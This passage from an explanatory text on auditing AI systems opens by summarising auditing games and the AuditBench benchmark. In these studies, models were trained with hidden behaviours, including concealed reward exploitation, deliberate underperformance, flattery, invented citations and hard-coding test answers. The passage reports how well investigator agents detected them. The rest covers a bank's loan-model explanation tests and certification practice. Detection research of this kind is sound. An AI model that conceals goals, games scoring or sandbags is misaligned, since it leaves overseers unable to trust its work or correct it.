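For language models, the nearest equivalent of a fault test is an *auditing game*, in which one group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model and teams who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such games from 2025. In one, Marks and others trained a model to have the objective of exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found it. In the other, by Taylor and others, teams had to identify models that deliberately underperformed, and prompting alone was not enough.

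Three out of four is encouraging, but four teams is a very small number. If they had been chosen at random from such teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. It is also hard to compare tools, because the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by using an AI agent as the investigator.

Their benchmark contains 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a version at length, then made ten guesses about its behaviour. Another model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each version with each choice of tools.

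With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful tools changed the form of the conversation. In *text completion*, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In *prefilling*, the investigator chooses the first words of the model's answer.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Change in points |
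|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% | −0.5 to −1.0 |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the results. Without it, the same three techniques did not help on average, largely because the investigator used them poorly. The investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model under investigation would probably have written anyway.

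#### Tools that worked alone but not in an investigation

A tool can produce good evidence when researchers test it by itself, yet fail to improve the investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but didn't know how to interpret it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

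Other tools distracted investigators from better approaches. Investigators who read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found that the model deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but found that it withheld information to protect animals in 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty did the most damage because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

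Access to the model's internals helped only in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. Ordinary chat exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8, and a tool that describes activations in words in 14. Prefilling with the helper model exposed it in 15 runs without any access to the internals. The researchers had tuned their tools on this model, among others, so the figures may overstate how well they all work.

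How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the choice of tool. Some models learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. Text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that learned from documents and received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that learned from conversations and received the stronger kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat. Nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future system whose fault developed by accident, so an auditor can't assume that the 58.0% average applies to her case.

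The benchmark is also lenient. The investigator gets ten guesses, and all 56 models have something wrong with them, so it is never penalized for accusing a sound model. On the other hand, newer models have overtaken Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. The results apply most directly to investigations that rely on AI agents, as METR's study of the Hugging Face attack largely did. But people may also fail to act on good evidence, as the data scientists did when they saw the jump at age 38 and accepted it.

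A bank choosing between explanation tools should compare complete investigations done with each tool against investigations done with ordinary access alone. If a tool doesn't help, the records of each investigation will show whether the specialists ignored it, misread its results or spent their time on false leads. Specialists who ignored the tool need training or a tool that is easier to use, while false leads may be a reason to drop it.

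### The loan model's prediction test

The bank recruits 20 specialists and divides them at random into two groups of ten. Both groups study the same example records with the model's estimates, and one group also gets the explanation with the separate effects and the interaction. Each specialist then predicts, for 20 new cases, whether the model's estimate will be above or below the level at which the bank refuses a loan. The group with the explanation is right in 156 of 200 predictions (78%), compared with 120 of 200 (60%) for the group without it.

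If all 400 judgements were independent, the standard error of this gain would be

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) = 0.045, or 4.5 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, so it would run from 9.1 to 26.9 points, and the explanation would pass easily.

But the judgements are not independent, because each specialist made 20 of them. Someone who has grasped the interaction will tend to get many cases right, and someone who has misunderstood it will repeat the same mistake. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

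1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. If ρ is 0, the judgements are independent and nothing changes. If ρ is 1, each person's 20 judgements contain no more information than one. The standard error grows by the square root of the multiplier.

| Correlation within a person (ρ) | Variance multiplied by | Standard error | Lower end of the 95% interval | Against the 5-point criterion |
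|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 points | 9.1 points | Pass |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 6.3 points | 5.6 points | Pass |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 7.7 points | 2.9 points | Fail |

The conclusion changes at a correlation of about 0.06. The bank can't reliably estimate the correlation from how much the individual scores vary, because ten scores are far too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from one of 0.1. In the group with the explanation, the standard deviation should be about 2.6 correct answers if the correlation is 0.05 and about 3.2 if it is 0.1.

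Even the pass at 0.05 is doubtful, because the multiplier of 1.96 suits large samples. With only 20 people in two groups, statisticians would normally use about 2.10, which moves the lower end of the interval from 5.6 to 4.7 points. The bank should record that the explanation probably helps, but that the study has not shown that it meets the criterion.

A second study should recruit more specialists rather than give the same number more cases. If ρ is 0.1 and the two percentages stay the same, 10 people per group with 40 cases each would raise the lower end only to 4.1 points, while 20 people per group with 20 cases each would raise it to 7.3 with the same number of judgements. The bank has to fix the number of people in advance, because adding specialists until the result passed would give an explanation that falls short a good chance of eventually passing.

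The new study should also use more than one set of cases. If everybody judges the same 20 applicants, the result may depend on those applicants, and the correction for people doesn't account for this.

The bank can also learn from the 44 judgements that were wrong even with the explanation. If most concern applicants with both high debt and late payments, the specialists are probably overlooking how the two interact, and a clearer layout might be enough. If most concern the self-employed, the explanation may leave out something the model does with their records, and the developers should test the explanation's fidelity for that group before changing the layout.

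## Judging the evidence as a whole and keeping the judgement valid

The external auditor must now combine the results for the bank's three criteria into one judgement. An average would mislead, because good records cannot make up for a validation team that doesn't understand the model. Many assessment frameworks also lack a widely accepted way to combine risks, as Forster, Schilling and colleagues note in *AI Assessment in Practice*, which describes a certification scheme they developed with the company CertX.

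Poretschkin and colleagues ask the assessor to make reasoned judgements at three levels. For each risk area, such as transparency for experts, she records every requirement the system fails to meet or only partly meets. For the whole transparency dimension, she grades the remaining risks together as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. Finally, she compares the dimensions, because a measure that helps one can harm another. For example, detailed explanations can help attackers. A gap may remain if it is within reasonable limits and the company can plausibly show that such a trade-off makes it unavoidable. None of the gaps in the loan file qualifies, because the bank could close all of them with more testing.

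### The loan file

| Criterion | Test | Result | Gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors can reproduce all of 1,000 sampled decisions | Replay from the records | 988 matched at first, and all 1,000 after a repair | Both runs used the same decisions | Auditors can trace these decisions, but need a fresh sample to confirm the repair |
| The explanation predicts single resets with a mean error of at most 3 points | Reset one factor and rerun the model | Shapley values failed with an error of 4, and the version with the interaction passed with 0 | One applicant, whose runs also supplied the explanation | Developers can use it for this applicant, but not yet to plan repairs for everyone |
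| The explanation raises specialists' accuracy by at least 5 points, at the lower end of the 95% interval | Two groups of ten predict 20 cases each | A gain of 18 points, which passes only if the correlation within a person is about 0.05 or lower | Nobody knows the correlation, and the explanation has since changed | The validation team cannot yet rely on it for approval |

The bank changed the explanation because of the user test. Most of the 44 wrong predictions concerned applicants with both high debt and late payments, so the bank moved the interaction between the two to the top of the page and added a worked example. The four numbers are the same, so the fidelity result still holds. The bank has to run the user test again with more specialists, because those in the study read the earlier version of the page.

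The auditor could defend this verdict:

Auditors can reproduce the sampled decisions from the bank's records, subject to a replay of a fresh sample. For the one applicant examined, the explanation correctly predicts the effect of resetting any single factor. We do not know whether it does so for other applicants, or whether its current version helps specialists as much as the bank requires. The validation team might therefore approve a model whose errors it does not anticipate. We consider this risk unacceptable for automatic decisions, but acceptable until the bank completes the missing tests if a credit analyst makes each decision and treats the model's estimate as one piece of evidence. This judgement covers only the versions of the model, data preparation, decision rules and explanation listed in the file.

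She could not defend the shorter claim that specialists understand the model, because the only test of their understanding was inconclusive. She should also state who ran each test. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, an assessment has a higher level of assurance when the assessor runs her own tests than when she relies on the developer's results.

### Methods that share a criterion

Sometimes one criterion needs several methods. To trace a disputed decision, for example, the auditor replays the stored record and compares it with the credit agency's file. The catalogue's requirement ME-05 applies to such combinations of explanation methods. Poretschkin and colleagues want the company to show that the combination meets the criterion completely. If possible, the company must search for gaps and document the outcome. Otherwise it must explain why no gap can exist.

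The auditor can search for gaps by planting an error at each stage and seeing which method catches it. The comparison catches a wrong debt figure, and the replay catches a change in the preparation code. But if the bank's employment-letter system records eight months for somebody who has worked for fourteen, both methods miss the error, because the credit agency's file doesn't cover employment and the replay starts from the recorded eight months. The bank needs a third check that compares a sample of the recorded figures with the letters.

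### Effects of the surrounding system

All the explanation tests in the file concern the model, but the applicant receives a decision from the whole system. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 25%, and a separate rule in its software refuses anyone who has recently paid late. Resetting the applicant's debt would lower the estimate from 42% to 24%, as the explanation predicts, but the bank would still refuse the loan under the late-payment rule.

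Under requirement ME-07, the company must document that embedding the model in a larger system does not impair its transparency. If there is good reason to suspect it does, the company repeats the explanation tests on the embedded model. Poretschkin and colleagues allow these tests to replace the earlier ones if the company can justify it. The bank should keep both, because a failure in the whole system doesn't show whether the model or a later rule caused it. If the bank has already changed the surrounding software to fix such a problem, the file should include the history of changes and, where possible, the tests of earlier versions.

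The surrounding system can also help specialists (requirement ME-08), for example by sending inputs that produced uncertain or wrong predictions to a server, where developers examine them separately. The bank could collect applications on which the model and the credit analyst disagree. These would probably reveal more faults than a random sample of the same size, but they contain personal data, so the bank has to include the collection in its data protection assessment.

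### A published assessment

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to software that recognises emotions in faces. The software is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression.

It was their second attempt. The first, which Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) describe in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, ended without a positive result. The original developers had moved on, and although one of them answered questions, there was no team to supply missing documents or repair the system. The assessors could not tell from the available documents which trained model the installation used or which emotions it had learned to recognise, so they had to assume that it was the standard model with four emotions. They judged that the system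 could be certified for reliability with better testing and documentation, but not for fairness without significant further work.

For the 2026 assessment, Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the model so that they could change it. The rebuilt version was right about 54% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 27%, close to the 25% that an even guess among four emotions would give. The accuracy figures did not show this mismatch, which they take as a sign that the model was unreliable. The training objective may be part of the cause, because it compared only the direction of the network's outputs with the correct answer and so did not train the network to produce realistic probabilities.

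They then enlarged the network, added training images and labelled them by gender, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above the 60% target, and confidence rose to 78.7%. They concluded that the new model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness, but stressed that this did not establish compliance with the EU AI Act.

An independent assessor would have questioned three points. If both averages cover the same images, the new model's confidence is about 10 points higher than its accuracy, so it has gone from underconfident to overconfident. The original network had about 15,600 trainable parameters and the reconstruction has about 1,700, according to the paper, so findings about one may not apply to the other. For people aged 70 or over, the new model was right only 45.61% of the time. The researchers did not fix this because they could not find more training data and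 older people are not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that other uses would need a fix before certification, and that assessing their own system is different from independent certification.

The exercise provides no evidence about whether specialists could understand the model. In their first attempt, Autischer and colleagues rated the need for transparency as low because a lack of it would hardly affect the installation's safety or usefulness. They therefore skipped the transparency dimension, and the 2026 assessment again covered only reliability and fairness. The rating is reasonable for visitors to an art installation. But the transparency dimension includes auditability, so skipping it also removed the requirements for stored model versions and traceable data. Missing information had been one of the main obstacles to the first attempt. An assessor who gives transparency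 a low rating should check whether she still needs these records.

Autischer and colleagues also point out that the catalogue deals with documentation and never directly with code. They found the low confidence only when they tested the model. For the loan file too, the auditor should run the system herself and treat the bank's documents as claims to check.

Other schemes do include transparency. *Towards the Certification of AI based Systems* (Denzel, 2024) works through an example focused on reliability and transparency, linking each objective to a means of compliance, which is a process, document or technical method that would satisfy it. Forster and colleagues list 29 transparency objectives and 53 means of compliance. One objective is to identify and document methods that meet the specified need for explanation. Its listed means involve documenting or applying those methods, so an assessor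 would still need separate evidence that the explanations match the model.

### When the system falls short

If the repeated tests also fail, the bank can narrow the model's use, choose a simpler model, add independent checks or decide not to deploy the model.

Narrowing a system's use works best when the failures are concentrated in one group. If the explanation works for employees but not for the self-employed, the bank can send self-employed applicants to an analyst and use the model for everyone else. Poretschkin and colleagues ask companies to state where nobody should use a system. For this limit to work in practice, the bank's software has to recognise the excluded applicants, and the auditor should test it on borderline cases, such as an employee with a small business. It would be much harder to exclude visitors over 70 from a public art installation.

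A simpler model is attractive when it is nearly as accurate as a more complex one. Poretschkin and colleagues require companies to document which models they considered and, if they did not choose an interpretable one, to explain why. An additive model in log-odds that kept the three separate effects would give the loan applicant about 37% instead of 42%, because it would leave out the extra effect of having both high debt and late payments. If the additive model predicts actual defaults about as well as the present one, the bank could switch to it but would still have to test whether specialists read the curves correctly.

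Independent checks suit systems such as the pedestrian detector, for which no readable model is likely to be accurate enough. A radar might detect a person the camera network missed, and the car could brake even if nobody could explain the miss. But these checks are hard to keep independent. A second loan model trained on the same records would learn the same errors, and an analyst who sees the 42% before she reads the application may agree with it. The bank could ask her to record her own judgement first. Every check that can override the model makes the final decision harder to trace, so the bank would have to repeat the tests on the whole system.

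The case for not deploying is strongest when errors are severe or irreversible, or when nobody would discover them, as when the bank refuses sound applicants. The main argument for deploying is that somebody still has to make the decisions. If the alternative is loan officers who decide inconsistently and keep poor records, applicants may be worse off without the model, so the bank should compare the model with the officers on the same cases. In some fields, the law prohibits deployment however well the system can be explained. Autischer and colleagues note that the EU has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces and education since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

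The bank should try the simpler model first, and analysts can keep making the decisions until it has the results.

### Changes that void the judgement

The auditor's verdict applies only to the system she tested. *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways an assessment can become outdated. *Model drift* can occur when the model trains further on new data during operation. *Concept drift* occurs when changes in laws, social values or hardware lead to new requirements. Many researchers also use this second term when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, as when a recession makes the same debt riskier.

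| Change | What no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The bank retrains the model | Findings about the old model's behaviour and explanations | Replay with the new version, fidelity, error rates by group, and the user test if the effects have shifted beyond a set limit |
| Different people apply, but the model stays the same | Findings from samples of earlier applicants | Fidelity and error rates on recent applicants |
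| Developers change the data preparation or a decision rule | The link from the raw record to the decision | Replay, the search for gaps, error rates, and explanation tests on the whole system |
| The bank adopts a new explanation tool or layout | Findings about the old explanation | The user test, and fidelity if the method or any number has changed |
| An AI agent gains access to a new tool | Findings about its behaviour over long tasks | Checks that the logs record the tool's use, and tests of whole tasks with the tool available |
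| Another base model replaces the one that reads employment letters | All findings about the letter system | Every test of the letter system, then a sample of complete loan decisions |
| The law changes, or new specialists take over | The criteria, or the evidence that these specialists understand the explanation | A review of the criteria, and the user test with the new group |

A retrained model needs new tests even if its accuracy hardly changes, because the effects of debt and late payments on its predictions may have shifted. Autischer and colleagues repeated their whole assessment of reliability and fairness after improving their model.

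If the bank replaces its base model, its earlier results no longer apply, but its criteria may still hold. Mock and colleagues argue that an application's requirements depend on its purpose rather than the technology behind it. The bank can therefore keep its test letters and its target for correctly recorded employment, but not any probes or transcoders, because it trained them on the old model's activations.

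Fixed review dates alone are not enough. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* certification involves an annual monitoring audit and recertification after three years. These audits can catch gradual changes, such as a shift in who applies for loans, but a bank that retrains every month could use a dozen models between audits. Poretschkin and colleagues want companies to set a regular review interval, consider which events should trigger an extra review, and decide in advance how large a deviation needs correction. They prefer test data collected in operation to the data used before launch.

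Automation makes frequent reviews practical. Forster and colleagues use an automated pipeline for their technical tests, and the bank could run its replay and fidelity tests the same way after every retraining. The user test takes people's time, so the bank needs a rule for when to repeat it. It could repeat the test whenever a new interaction appears or one of the four effects in the explanation moves by more than 3 points, the tolerance it already uses for fidelity.

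Poretschkin and colleagues allow a positive assessment before a system goes into operation, based partly on the reviews the company plans. An assessment during operation should check that these reviews take place. The bank's auditor should therefore ask for the dated test results from the latest retraining as well as the written procedure.
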